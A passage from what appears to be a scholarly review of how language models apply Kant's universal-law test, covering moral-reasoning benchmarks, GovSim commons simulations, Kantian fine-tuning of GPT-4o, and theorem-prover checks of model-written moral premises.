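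Making the criteria more general would also be a mistake for Kant's test. A strict criterion for Mara might require the answer to explain that her excuse would stop working because clients would no longer believe it. This criterion belongs to a single line of argument and makes two demands at once, so a reviewer who applied the rule about generality would probably loosen it to something like "considers how the excuse affects trust". An answer that said only that trust in business would decline would then get full credit, even though it confuses a contradiction with a bad result.

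Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics of this kind don't test whether a recommendation fits the reasoning behind it. They write that such a test would have to check for logical fallacies and for coherence with the main argument, which the present method doesn't do. A judgment of universalizability depends on this fit, because the verdict has to follow from the reasoning about the imagined world.

The automatic grader, GPT-oss-120b, is less of a worry. On general dilemmas, it matched one expert's decisions about as well as a second expert did, with F1 scores of 77 and 75. But Chiu and colleagues ran this check on the general criteria, and the grader may be worse at detecting a real contradiction in an answer than at detecting whether the answer mentions a stakeholder.

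### Deontological reasons in trolley problems

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, studied the kinds of reasons models give. They wrote 640 versions of a trolley problem in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose which of two people or groups to save. The versions vary the number of people and their age, gender, social status and fitness.

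Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the models' reasons into 16 types. Eight count as consequentialist, meaning they appeal to outcomes, such as saving the most lives or saving the person who will contribute most to society. The other eight are deontological, meaning they appeal to rules, duties or fairness.

Samway and colleagues prompted models either to reason before deciding or to decide first and then explain. Consequentialist reasons made up about 53% of the consequentialist and deontological total when models reasoned first, and 61.5% when they explained afterwards (differences between the two shares of 0.052 and 0.230). Reasoning before the decision therefore leaned very slightly consequentialist on average, although the abstract describes it as favoring deontological principles. Some models did favor deontological reasons when they reasoned first.

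The gap between models' more Kantian reasoning and their more utilitarian explanations doesn't show that the explanations conceal the real reasons for a particular choice. The reasoning and the explanations came from separate runs with different prompts, and the choices differed as well. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first.

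Across models, the reasons given before a decision were more closely related to the choice than the explanations given afterwards. This suggests that a Kantian program should make the model write down the maxim and describe the universalized world before it gives a verdict, because an explanation written later may have little to do with how the model reached that verdict. But the finding is only a correlation, and a model can also reason toward a verdict it was already likely to give.

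The study provides very little evidence about universalizability. The eight deontological types include appeals to the law, choosing at random, protecting the vulnerable and favoring humans over animals, but none covers whether everyone could act on the same principle. A correct use of Kant's test might even be classified as consequentialist. For example, the maxim "When I can't save both groups, I will save the larger one, in order to save as many people as possible" passes on the practical reading, because the goal would still be met if every driver acted on it. A model that explained this would mention the number of lives, and the grader could easily label its answer "Max Number of Lives".

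The labels don't predict choices very well either. Models that more often cited the equal value of all lives, a reason labeled deontological, tended to save the larger group more often.

### What the word "must" does

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether words such as "must", "should" and "ought to" lead models to identify obligations where there are none. They added one of these words to everyday sentences that they treated as expressing no obligation, then asked models whether the original and altered sentences were "deontic", meaning about duty or obligation. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, classified 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones as deontic.

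People react to these words too, but less strongly. Adding them to everyday sentences raised the average human rating of obligation from 1.90 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 5, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

The wording of the question probably explains part of the effect. Linguists often call a sentence deontic because of words like "should", so a model that says yes to "You should carry an umbrella" may be classifying the grammar correctly. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence demands compliance in all cases, GPT-4o said yes to almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the added word. Some other models still said yes more often with the added word.

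The effect was also weaker when models had to reason about a situation. In 110 scenarios where someone had an obligation but couldn't fulfill it, the added words made little difference to whether models judged that the person still had to comply. Giving models four worked examples and asking them to reason also reduced the share of altered everyday sentences that they labeled as obligations, from 88% to 28% averaged over six models.

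Park and colleagues tested sentences rather than maxims, and the models are now old, but the result suggests an easy check for a Kantian program. Mara might tell it "I will say I was ill" or "I must say I was ill, or I'll lose the contract". The "must" expresses pressure, not a duty. The circumstances, act and goal are the same in both versions, so if the verdict changes, the model has reacted to the wording.

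### Testing the judgment itself

These studies share some weaknesses with most of the field. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 evaluations of moral competence in language models from 2020 to 2025. Fifty-two compared the models' judgments with a supposed correct answer, such as the opinion of crowdworkers or experts. Thirty-three required models to justify their verdicts, but none of the 69 investigated whether the verdicts actually rested on those justifications.

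Snoswell and colleagues object to testing models against correct answers, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They would rather check whether a model's verdicts stay within reasonable bounds, rest on adequate reasons and are consistent across similar cases. Their objection is a good one when the benchmark question is whether Mara acted wrongly, but it has less force when the question is whether her excuse would still keep her the contract if everyone in her position made it. People may disagree about the facts or the right reading of Kant, but if a researcher states both in the prompt, the question has an answer that doesn't depend on whether one agrees with Kant.

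Chiu and colleagues tested whether written reasoning affects a model's verdict by replacing the thinking traces of three models with arguments by human experts. The models changed their choice in 1% to 10% of cases when the expert argued for the action they had already chosen, and in 81% to 92% when the expert argued for the opposite action. So the reasoning in a trace can determine the verdict, but this doesn't prove that the model's own reasoning had determined its original choice.

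Such flexibility is understandable in dilemmas with good arguments on both sides. But in a universal-law test, it would be a serious fault for a model to accept a bad argument just as easily, for example that Mara's maxim passes because one more lie won't destroy anyone's trust. That argument covers only a single lie, while the test is about what would happen if everyone acted on the maxim. Researchers could insert invalid arguments like this and count how often models accept them.

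The two studies with the most recent models don't measure how often a 2026 model finds the contradiction in a maxim or invents one where there is none. Zhu and Lazar tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on general dilemmas, without asking them to universalize anything. Kierans and colleagues had models of similar age reconstruct published arguments. Their sample argument from deontology concerns the Means Principle, a rule against using people as means, which is a different part of the theory from universalizability.

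Measuring how well language models judge universalizability would not be very difficult. Snoswell and colleagues recommend dividing moral justification into steps and comparing models with human experts at each step. For Kant's test, a grader could check separately whether the model kept the maxim unchanged, described the right universalized world, and correctly judged whether the maxim's goal could still be achieved there.

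Researchers could also change one fact and keep the maxim the same. In one version of Mara's story, clients stop believing the excuse once every late freelancer who was not ill uses it. In another, most late freelancers really are ill, and clients still believe the excuse when all the others use it. On the practical reading, Mara's maxim fails in the first version and passes in the second. A model that applies the test should change its verdict, while one that simply treats lying as wrong will probably give the same verdict with a new reason.

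A theorem prover and a model finder could supply the correct answers for such pairs. Once a person has written the maxim and the facts as formulas and checked them, the prover can confirm that the first version contains a contradiction, and the model finder can confirm that the second does not. Researchers could then grade a language model on thousands of variations without using another language model as a judge.

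## Does universal reasoning change how language-model agents behave?

A model that correctly judges whether a maxim can be universalized might still not act on that judgment. Researchers have tried to bring universal reasoning into an agent's decisions either by adding a sentence to its prompt or by training it on examples. Both methods use the everyday question "what if everyone did that?", which is a looser test than Kant's.

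### What people mean by the question

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studied how people use this question in "threshold problems", where an act harms nobody if a few people do it but harms everyone if many do. In its main example, 20 vacationers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of the summer. One vacationer, John, wants to use the hook and knows from talking to all the others that none of them will, so his using it would do no harm.

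Participants' judgments of John's plan depended on why the others were abstaining. When nobody else wanted more fish, 76% found the plan acceptable. Only 44% found it acceptable when everybody else wanted the hook but had decided against it for the sake of the lake, although the actual consequences were the same in both cases.

Levine and colleagues explain this by saying that people imagine everyone feeling *free* to act, which is different from everyone acting. If we imagined everyone acting, it would be wrong to become a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone became one. The important number is therefore nᵢ, the number of "interested parties" who would act if they felt free to. Their model gives the probability that someone judges the act acceptable:

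`P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))`

U(0) is total welfare if nobody acts, and U(nᵢ) is total welfare if all the interested parties do. τ sets how strongly the difference between them affects the judgment, and β sets which way people lean when the difference is small. Under this model, it would be permissible to visit a museum at opening time to avoid the crowd, as long as few other visitors mind crowds.

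Many people don't reason this way. When Levine and colleagues varied the number of interested parties, 55% of participants approved of John's plan every time and 18% never did. Only the remaining 27% changed their answers, mostly around the threshold.

In the fishing example, John's plan also fails Kant's test on the practical reading, because if everyone used the hook, there would be no fish left for him to catch. To separate the two tests, Levine and colleagues made John a tour boat operator who can raise his profits with a new motor oil. If all the fishermen use the oil too, the fish die, but John's business does just as well. His maxim passes on the practical reading, but approval still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen also wanted the oil. Participants apparently considered everyone's welfare, not just whether John's goal would fail.

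### The fishing agents in GovSim

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, tried the same idea on language models in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100, so the agents can take 10 tons each every month for the full 12 months. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake collapses. Two other scenarios, about sheep on a shared pasture and factories on a river, use the same mathematics.

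With most models, the agents emptied the lake in the first month or two. Piatti and colleagues suspected that the agents failed to predict the effects of taking too much, so they added a sentence to each agent's memory: "if everyone fishes more than F tons, the lake population will shrink next month". F is an equal share of the largest catch that the lake can replace, so it is 10 tons when the lake is full and 6 tons when it holds 60.

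On average, the sentence added 4 months of survival and 29 units to each agent's total harvest. These averages leave out two cases where the agents already survived the full year. The effect varied widely between models and scenarios:

| Model | Fishery: months survived without → with the sentence | Pasture | Pollution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 8 | 1 → 5.6 | 1 → 2.6 |
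| Llama-3-70B | 1 → 12 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 12 |
| Qwen-110B | 6.6 → 12 | 3.2 → 12 | 3.6 → 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 → 12 | 1 → 10.4 | 1 → 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.4 → 8 | 1 → 5.8 | 1 → 8.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 → 12 | 2 → 10.4 | 5.8 → 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 → 12 | 6.6 → 12 | 9.2 → 12 |

These are large effects for one sentence, but it isn't clear that universal reasoning produced them. The researchers used a program to calculate F and generate a statement of what would happen if everyone exceeded it, so the agents didn't have to state their own plan as a maxim, imagine everyone acting on it, or work out the result.

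GPT-4o's catches suggest that the sentence helped by telling agents the exact safe limit. Without the sentence, the agents already kept the fish from running out for 12 months, but they were too cautious and caught only 71 tons each out of a possible 120. With it, they caught 117. A moral reminder about what would happen if everyone took too much would hardly have made them take more.

Piatti and colleagues also tested whether models could calculate the limit themselves, and two models with the same improvement in the fishery differed sharply. Claude 3 Haiku found the right number in only 9% of problems, even when told to assume that everyone catches the same amount, so the sentence gave it an answer it usually couldn't work out. Llama-3-70B got all of these problems right, but when asked how much it would catch, it chose a sustainable amount only 4% of the time. It apparently didn't use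 the calculation when deciding. The sentence may have prompted Llama to think about everyone's catch, though it also gave Llama the number.

Two more versions of the prompt would help separate these explanations. One would give agents the safe number without mentioning what everyone does. The other would give no number and ask each agent what would happen if everyone caught as much as it planned to.

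GovSim also differs from John's situation because its five agents are copies of one model and are likely to behave alike. For them, "what if everyone did that?" is close to a forecast, whereas for John, who knows that the others will abstain, it is purely hypothetical. The agents' instructions also tell them to maximize their long-run income, which gives even a selfish agent a reason to protect the lake. A closer test would put one language-model agent among four that reliably catch 5 tons each. That agent could take 30 tons every month without shrinking a full lake, and we could see whether it would still take only 10 when it used universal reasoning.

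### Later versions of the experiment

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per setup and found much the same pattern. Among the newer models they added, GPT-4o-mini survived 1 month without the sentence and 12 with it. DeepSeek-V3 survived all 12 months without the sentence and caught nearly the maximum, so there was little room for improvement.

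Changing the story had a similar effect to adding the sentence. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version in which housemates must remove trash before it makes their house unlivable, which they describe as mathematically equivalent to the fishery. Most models that had failed in the fishery, including GPT-4o-mini, lasted 12 months in this version without any hint. This suggests that agents can fail in the fishery for reasons other than being unable to reason about what everyone does.

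The best example of agents doing the universal reasoning themselves comes from a group that mixed the two models. After a GPT-4o-mini agent called Luke caught 20 tons, a DeepSeek agent called John pointed out that the lake would run down "if we all start increasing our catches" and proposed a limit of 10 tons each, a figure nobody had given the agents. Luke agreed and said he now realized the lake wouldn't recover fast enough if everyone did what he had done. Groups of four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent survived the full year in every run, but with three GPT-4o-mini agents the lake collapsed in the first month, before anyone could talk.

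As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with and without the sentence on this year's leading models. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used GovSim to test a different kind of prompt, which asked agents to work out from the situation whether they needed to divide the resource and which share was theirs. The total gain was 400 with this prompt, compared with 207 when agents tried to predict one another's choices. The prompt still told agents what to look for, but they had to find the division themselves.

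Stronger models won't necessarily make such prompts unnecessary. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with shared contributions in which reasoning models took advantage of others' contributions more often. Agents may also find a good rule and then reject it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a harsher version of GovSim in which agents write their own laws as short programs and vote on them. The agents voted down laws that would have saved the group.

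### Training an agent to give weight to universal adoption

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, changed the model instead of the prompt. They first tried simply telling GPT-4o to balance self-interest with Kantian universalizability, but it cooperated at high rates whether they told it to be moral or selfish, and responded little to the payoffs. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on chosen examples, to maximize a utility function from economics:

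`u = (1 − κ) × Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) π(ζ) + κ × Σ η(x, x, ζ) π(ζ)`

Here x is the agent's strategy, ŷ is what it believes about the other player, and ζ is a possible sequence of moves. π is the agent's payoff from that sequence, and η is the sequence's probability. The first sum is the payoff the agent expects given its belief about the other player. The second is the payoff it would expect if the other player used the same strategy as the agent. The Kantian weight κ (kappa) determines how much the second sum counts. Lu and colleagues trained a "moral" agent with κ = 0.5 and a "rational" one with κ = 0.

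All 400 training examples for each agent were sequential prisoner's dilemmas. One player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the other sees that choice before making its own. Each agent is equally likely to move first or second. For example, both players might get 65 points if they cooperate and 25 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and the cooperator gets 10. In the training examples, the agent believes that 33% of people cooperate when moving first, 28% cooperate after the other player cooperates, and 11% cooperate after the other player defects.

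An agent that always defects has an expected score of 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 25 = 32.15 points when it moves first and 0.33 × 90 + 0.67 × 25 = 46.45 when it moves second, for an average of 39.3. Against a copy of itself, it gets 25. An agent that cooperates when it moves first and copies the other player's move when it moves second has an expected score of 0.28 × 65 + 0.72 × 10 = 25.4 moving first and 0.33 × 65 + 0.67 × 25 = 38.2 moving second, for an average of 31.8, but it gets 65 against a copy of itself.

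| Strategy | Expected opponent | Copy of itself | Utility if κ = 0 | Utility if κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 39.3 | 25 | 39.3 | 32.2 |
| Cooperate first and return cooperation | 31.8 | 65 | 31.8 | 48.4 |

The best strategy is to always defect when κ = 0, and to cooperate and return cooperation when κ = 0.5. The moral agent cooperated and returned cooperation in all 50 test runs. But ordinary GPT-4o nearly always did too, so we can learn little from this game about what the training changed.

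Lu and colleagues estimated the κ that best described each agent's choices across all the games. The estimate was 0.05 for ordinary GPT-4o, 0.10 for people in an earlier study, and 0.41 for the moral agent. Training moved the moral agent's behavior in the intended direction. But the rational agent's estimate also rose, to 0.17, even though its training examples used κ = 0, so the estimates are a rough guide at best.

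The training transferred poorly to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide points and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Lu and colleagues say that a Kantian agent should propose an unequal split and accept any offer. The moral agent always proposed an equal split and accepted the most unequal offer only 2% of the time.

They also had pairs of agents set prices as competing sellers. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, two moral agents charged 1.64 on average, two rational agents 1.73 and two ordinary GPT-4o agents 1.84. Lu and colleagues regard the moral agents' low prices under a more competitive prompt as consistent with universalizability. But the utility function counts only the seller's own profit, not any benefit to customers from low prices. The two sellers would together earn 67.5 if both charged the monopoly price of 1.93, compared with 44.6 at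 the competitive price of 1.47. Giving weight to what happens when both sellers charge the same price should therefore push prices up.

### Comparing payoffs is not looking for a contradiction

An agent using GovSim's sentence or the κ formula considers what happens when everyone acts the same way, as in Kant's test. The agent then compares outcomes, whereas Kant asks whether a person can will the maxim and the universal law together. If all five GovSim agents take 11 tons from a full lake, the remaining 45 tons grow back to 90. The stock has shrunk, consistent with the warning in GovSim's sentence, but everyone has caught plenty of fish, so there is no practical contradiction yet. The κ formula also lets an agent weigh universal payoffs against its own advantage, while a maxim that fails Kant's test is forbidden however much the agent would gain.

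Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, offer a different justification for comparing outcomes. They treat universalization as a low-effort substitute for asking everyone affected to negotiate, and cite GovSim as a promising use of it. The substitute assumes that everyone would follow the same policy and that the negotiators would judge policies by a criterion chosen in advance. These assumptions are reasonable for choosing a fishing limit.

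They are less reasonable when an act exploits someone's trust. In another of Lu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, mutual cooperation gives each player only 45 points and mutual defection 15, while a lone defector still gets 90 and the cooperator 10. Suppose everyone cooperates when moving first and defects when moving second. The first player gets 10 and the second gets 90, so an agent equally likely to be either expects 50, more than the 45 from universal cooperation. With κ = 0.5 and the training beliefs, this strategy has a utility of 39.9, compared with 33.7 for returning cooperation. The moral agent returned cooperation in only 32% of runs of this game, while ordinary GPT-4o did so in 90%.

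Lu and colleagues describe defection here as justified under Kantian reasoning, but on the practical reading it fails in the same way as the false promise. The second player's maxim is to defect after the first player cooperates, to get the 90 points. If everyone acted on this maxim, first players would know that they would get 10 points by cooperating and 15 by defecting, so they would defect, and nobody would get the 90. The formula doesn't account for this because first players still cooperate under its universal strategy.

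## What happens when a language model writes the premises and a theorem prover checks them?

A theorem prover could find the contradiction that Lu and colleagues' formula misses, but only if it is given the premise that first players stop cooperating once they expect the second player to defect. In a hybrid system, a language model would have to supply that premise. Nobody seems to have tested how well language models supply such premises for a universal law. The closest evidence comes from systems in which a model explains why an act is wrong, or why a doctor ought to give a treatment, and a prover checks whether the conclusion follows from the explanation.

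These systems use the kind of refinement loop that a Kantian hybrid could adopt, although none of them universalizes maxims. They also have reported success rates, unlike Singh's and Olson's hand-written examples.

### Logic-Explainer

Logic-Explainer is the system that explained why crushing a frog is wrong. Quan and colleagues built it in 2024 on GPT-3.5, one of the first models behind ChatGPT, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. Before the loop starts, a separate program works out who does what to whom, and GPT-3.5 receives this analysis with the moral rules and two worked examples. The model translates its facts into Prolog, a logic programming language. If a proof fails, it can add missing facts and revise its guess about which norm the act violates.

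Quan and colleagues tested the system on 311 sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of everyday moral situations. They compared it with chain-of-thought prompting, which simply asks the model to reason step by step. An explanation counts as valid if the solver proves the violation that the model guessed. A separate F1 score, here out of 100, measures whether the guess matches the norm that human annotators chose:

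| Method | Valid, easy sentences | Valid, hard sentences | Right norm, easy | Right norm, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 22.9% | 10.3% | 54.5 | 54.1 |
| Logic-Explainer, no revision | 40.4% | 31.7% | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| Logic-Explainer, three revisions | 65.1% | 55.2% | 57.6 | 58.6 |
| People | | | 85.1 | 83.4 |

Three rounds of revision raised the share of valid explanations by about 24 percentage points, but the score for finding the right norm rose by only 4.8 points on easy sentences and 0.3 on hard ones. Revision makes the model's facts consistent with its guess about the norm, but that guess can still be wrong.

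It is better at removing unnecessary premises. Before any revision, 86.6% of the valid explanations of easy sentences contained facts that the proof didn't need. After three rounds, only 4.6% did, so a human reader has fewer premises to check.

One test sentence was "I left from the prison without checking out". GPT-3.5 predicted that this violates the norm of authority and wrote that a prison is an institution of authority. The solver found no proof, because no premise connected leaving with disobedience. The model then wrote seven premises, including that leaving a prison without permission can be a form of disobedience toward the guards. With these, the solver found a proof, and three of the premises remained in the next round.

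The sentence doesn't mention permission, though. The speaker could be a visitor who forgot to sign out. GPT-3.5 filled a gap in the proof with a premise about people who leave without permission, and the solver couldn't check whether the speaker was one of them.

### Replacing the solver with Isabelle

The same group soon replaced the solver, which matched words approximately, with Isabelle. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) tested the new system, Explanation-Refiner, on 300 problems unrelated to ethics. The problems come from e-SNLI, a dataset about everyday scenes, and from two sets of science questions, QASC and WorldTree.

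*PEIRCE* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of this kind of loop. The premise is that an infant is crying in a crib, and the conclusion is that a baby is unhappy. The original explanation is that a crying infant is presumably unhappy. Isabelle can't prove the conclusion from this, because nothing connects the symbols for "infant" and "baby". The model adds the uncontroversial premise that an infant is a type of baby, and the proof succeeds.

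*Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) improves the loop in a successor called Faithful-Refiner. NLI, or natural language inference, is the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Faithful-Refiner's model analyzes each sentence's grammar before translating it. The program also replaces the conclusion with "False" and has Isabelle try to prove it from the premises. If Isabelle succeeds, the premises contradict each other and the model has to repair them.

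These are the shares of explanations that Isabelle could verify before any revision and after up to ten rounds:

| System and model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4 | 36% → 84% | 12% → 55% | 2% → 37% |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 25% → 69% | 4% → 38% | 3% → 31% |
| Faithful-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 41% → 95% | 17% → 90% | 7% → 73% |

Translation was a major bottleneck. When GPT-4 replaced Llama 2, a weaker model, for translation alone, the share of e-SNLI explanations that the system successfully refined rose from 7% to 65%. More specific feedback also helped. With GPT-4o, Faithful-Refiner verified 56% of the WorldTree explanations when the feedback identified the failed step, but only 17% when it indicated just that the proof had failed.

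A verified explanation can still contain a false premise. In the 2024 tests, people checked the refined explanations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found no errors in e-SNLI or WorldTree and about 2% in QASC. Most of these errors were overgeneralizations, such as the claim that all tetrapods have four limbs, which is false because snakes are limbless tetrapods.

The rate is encouragingly low, but these datasets cover topics like violins, gravity and predators, on which a model has plenty of correct text to draw on. Each problem also starts from a conclusion known to be right, so the model has less need to invent false premises to support it.

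Errors about "all" and "some" are more worrying for a Kantian program. Faithful-Refiner prompts the model to check the quantifiers in its formulas against world knowledge. When Quan and colleagues removed this check, DeepSeek-V3's success rate fell by three points on WorldTree and rose slightly on the other two datasets. But the rate of quantifier errors that human reviewers found in WorldTree formulas increased from 31% to 38%. Isabelle can't detect such errors, and a claim that is too strong often makes a proof easier.

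Olson's third fact about lending has this fault, since it lets one false promise anywhere end all belief in promises. A language model could make the same mistake with Mara's excuse by writing that clients stop believing it if *someone* uses it falsely. Isabelle would then find a contradiction even sooner.

*PEIRCE*, a more general toolkit, deals with this limit by separating "hard" critics, such as Isabelle, which check whether the conclusion follows, from "soft" critics, which score the argument's plausibility and style. Soft critics might count new concepts or look for signs of uncertainty such as the word "probably". Their scores can help decide whether a bird chased by a cat is more likely to have flown away or caught a worm, but they are a poor guide to whether a premise is true. For example, "Clients may stop believing the excuse" would count as more uncertain than "Clients stop believing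 the excuse", though it is probably more accurate.

### Four logics for moral arguments

In January 2026, Farjami and colleagues extended Faithful-Refiner to moral reasoning to find out how much depends on the logic in which the model writes its formulas. Their dataset has 103 examples, each with premises, a conclusion and an explanation that connects them. Forty-seven concern bioethics, including 13 about euthanasia. The rest cover simpler patterns, such as inferring "you may" from "you must".

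They compared four logics. First-order logic has "all" and "some" but no built-in notion of obligation, so the model has to add rules about duties as premises. KD has an operator for obligation and a rule that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. DDLE adds obligations that hold only under a condition, and it ranks situations from ideal to worst. This helps with duties that arise when somebody has already done wrong. For example, Mara shouldn't lie to her client, but if she has, she should correct the lie. The Carmo and Jones logic, which Singh also used, adds a distinction between what ought to happen ideally and what ought to happen given how things now stand.

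GPT-4o produced these results with at most three revisions per example:

| Logic | Proved, all 103 examples | Proved, 47 bioethics examples | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.81% | 12.77% | 2.9% |
| KD | 77.67% | 76.60% | 1.9% |
| DDLE | 51.46% | 38.30% | 12.6% |
| Carmo and Jones | 74.76% | 82.98% | 5.8% |

The clearest result is that first-order logic does badly on moral arguments. It handled only 6 of the 47 bioethics examples, although it was the best of the four on common sense. KD and the Carmo and Jones logic were much closer to each other. KD handled more examples overall, 80 to 77, but fewer on bioethics, 36 to 39. With the second model in the study, an early DeepSeek model, KD led on bioethics by one example.

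The DeepSeek model also made more syntax errors in the two richer logics, in 16.5% of cases with DDLE and 19.4% with the Carmo and Jones logic, compared with 3.9% in first-order logic. Isabelle rejects malformed formulas, so these errors don't go undetected.

GPT-4o could evidently write usable formulas in the logic that Singh extended, but this is limited evidence that it could do so for a Kantian program. The moral arguments in this dataset mostly concern one person in one situation, and the instructions for KD have the model use a single letter for a whole action, such as "you stop the car". Expressing a universal law requires formulas about everyone in the same circumstances, with a goal attached, and these are harder to get right.

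The 77.67% success rate is the share of given conclusions that the system derived, so it also doesn't measure moral accuracy. Farjami and colleagues say they make no claim about how the cases ought to be decided, because they are interested in what explains a decision, whatever that decision is.

### The confused patient

The system may have to add something to derive a conclusion, as in the case of a patient who refuses a life-saving treatment while confused by a fever. The premises include the moral principles that you should respect other people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. According to the explanation, the refusal can be set aside because the patient isn't competent to decide. The system has to prove that you ought to give the treatment.

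Most people would accept this argument as it stands. Isabelle can't, because none of the sentences says that you ought to do what the remaining reason supports. Each logic led GPT-4o to a different first repair:

| Logic | How the formulas express "is a reason to" | What GPT-4o added first |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | A predicate | The refusal is normally a reason not to treat, unless the patient lacks competence |
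| KD | A single letter for the whole claim | If the benefit is the main consideration and the opposing reason drops out, you ought to treat |
| DDLE | A conditional obligation at first, later a single letter | A refusal that isn't autonomous is not a valid reason against treating |
| Carmo and Jones | A conditional obligation | If a refusal isn't autonomous, the obligation to give life-saving treatment takes precedence |

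Only the version in the Carmo and Jones logic ended in a proof. If a formula reduces "the benefit is a reason to treat" to a single letter, nothing follows from it about what anybody ought to do, and the model has to build the connection in further sentences. A conditional obligation already contains the connection. In outline, the successful proof needs three lines:

1. `O(Treat / NotAutonomous)`: given that the refusal is not autonomous, you ought to treat. This is the new premise.
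2. `NotAutonomous`: the refusal is not autonomous. This comes from the explanation.
3. `O(Treat)`: you ought to treat. This follows from the first two lines.

In the English version of the new premise, one duty "takes precedence" over another consideration, but the formula contains no comparison. It would be the same if GPT-4o had written "When a refusal is not autonomous, you ought to treat". Neither respect for autonomy nor the value of wellbeing appears in these lines. The hard part of the case was deciding what to do when the two principles seem to conflict. GPT-4o's first line supplied a rule for this, and Isabelle then confirmed that the rule applies to the case.

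Farjami and colleagues see this as a success for the combination. The model did find a way to express moral reasons in a logic that nobody had designed for them, and people no longer had to work out by hand how reasons lead to obligations, which would save a lot of work. But the loop makes a moral judgment look like the repair of a logical gap.

The moral premise the system added is too close to the conclusion. I don't think adding a moral premise was itself a problem, since the two principles alone don't settle the case and a person would also have needed one to write a valid proof.

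The original explanation suggests a more general principle that you ought to do something if you have a reason to do it and no remaining reason not to. It would apply to many of the other examples, so a mistake in it would probably show up in one of them. A rule about refusals that aren't autonomous applies to very little besides this case.

The formula may not even be right for all such cases. Suppose that years earlier, with a clear head, the patient had stated in writing that she never wanted this treatment. Her refusal today still isn't autonomous, so the formula implies that you ought to treat her. Isabelle would derive this because the earlier statement isn't in the premises.

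If somebody had given the system the opposite conclusion, that you ought *not* to give the treatment, the proof would have failed at a similar point. The model could then have written a premise that the duty not to force treatment on anyone takes precedence even when a refusal isn't autonomous. The new proof would have had the same three lines, with a "not" in the first and last. Farjami and colleagues didn't try this, so we don't know how often GPT-4o would write such a premise, but nothing in Isabelle would prevent it.

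Kant's test makes some bad premises easier to detect. The facts needed to condemn Mara's excuse are about what clients believe and what lets her keep the contract, and they don't mention duties. If a Kantian program found an obligation among its background premises, it could flag an error. This advantage is smaller for the duty to help others, because that proof needs a premise about what every agent must will.

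### Can the model do the deduction itself?

One reason to use a prover, even if the model makes the difficult judgment, is that models have been unreliable at deductions about duties, including simple ones. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested five models on short inferences with words like "must" and "may". GPT-4o got 84% of the single-premise problems right without examples, and 97% when the prompt included one worked example of each pattern.

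Models were sometimes inconsistent. They tended to accept that if you aren't permitted to do something, you aren't obliged to do it, but they often rejected the logically equivalent claim that if you are obliged to do something, you are permitted to do it. In one case GPT-4o denied that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". I have some sympathy for that answer, because "can choose to" suggests that you may also choose not to, so the wording of the test accounts for part of the problem.

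The effect of content is harder to excuse, because the logical patterns were the same throughout. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o was right on 94% of the problems whose statements fit common sense, 87% of those with made-up words, and 72% of those whose statements contradicted common sense, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children".

Unlike a language model that is biased toward believable conclusions, Isabelle checks a deduction the same way whether its terms refer to the care of children or are nonsense words. For Kant's test, this matters most when the verdict is unwelcome, as with the maxim of killing out of hatred. But Isabelle checks only the deduction, and a model with this bias may also choose premises that lead to believable conclusions.

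Models can also make mistakes about when someone has violated a duty. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classic puzzle in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule. In one example, the rule is that if it is sunny, the guard must unlock the door. Catching a violation requires turning over the card that says it is sunny and the card that says the guard left. Only three of nine open models chose those two cards, and four included the card that says the guard unlocks the door, which can't reveal a violation. This example was selected to illustrate errors, so the results don't give a general error rate.

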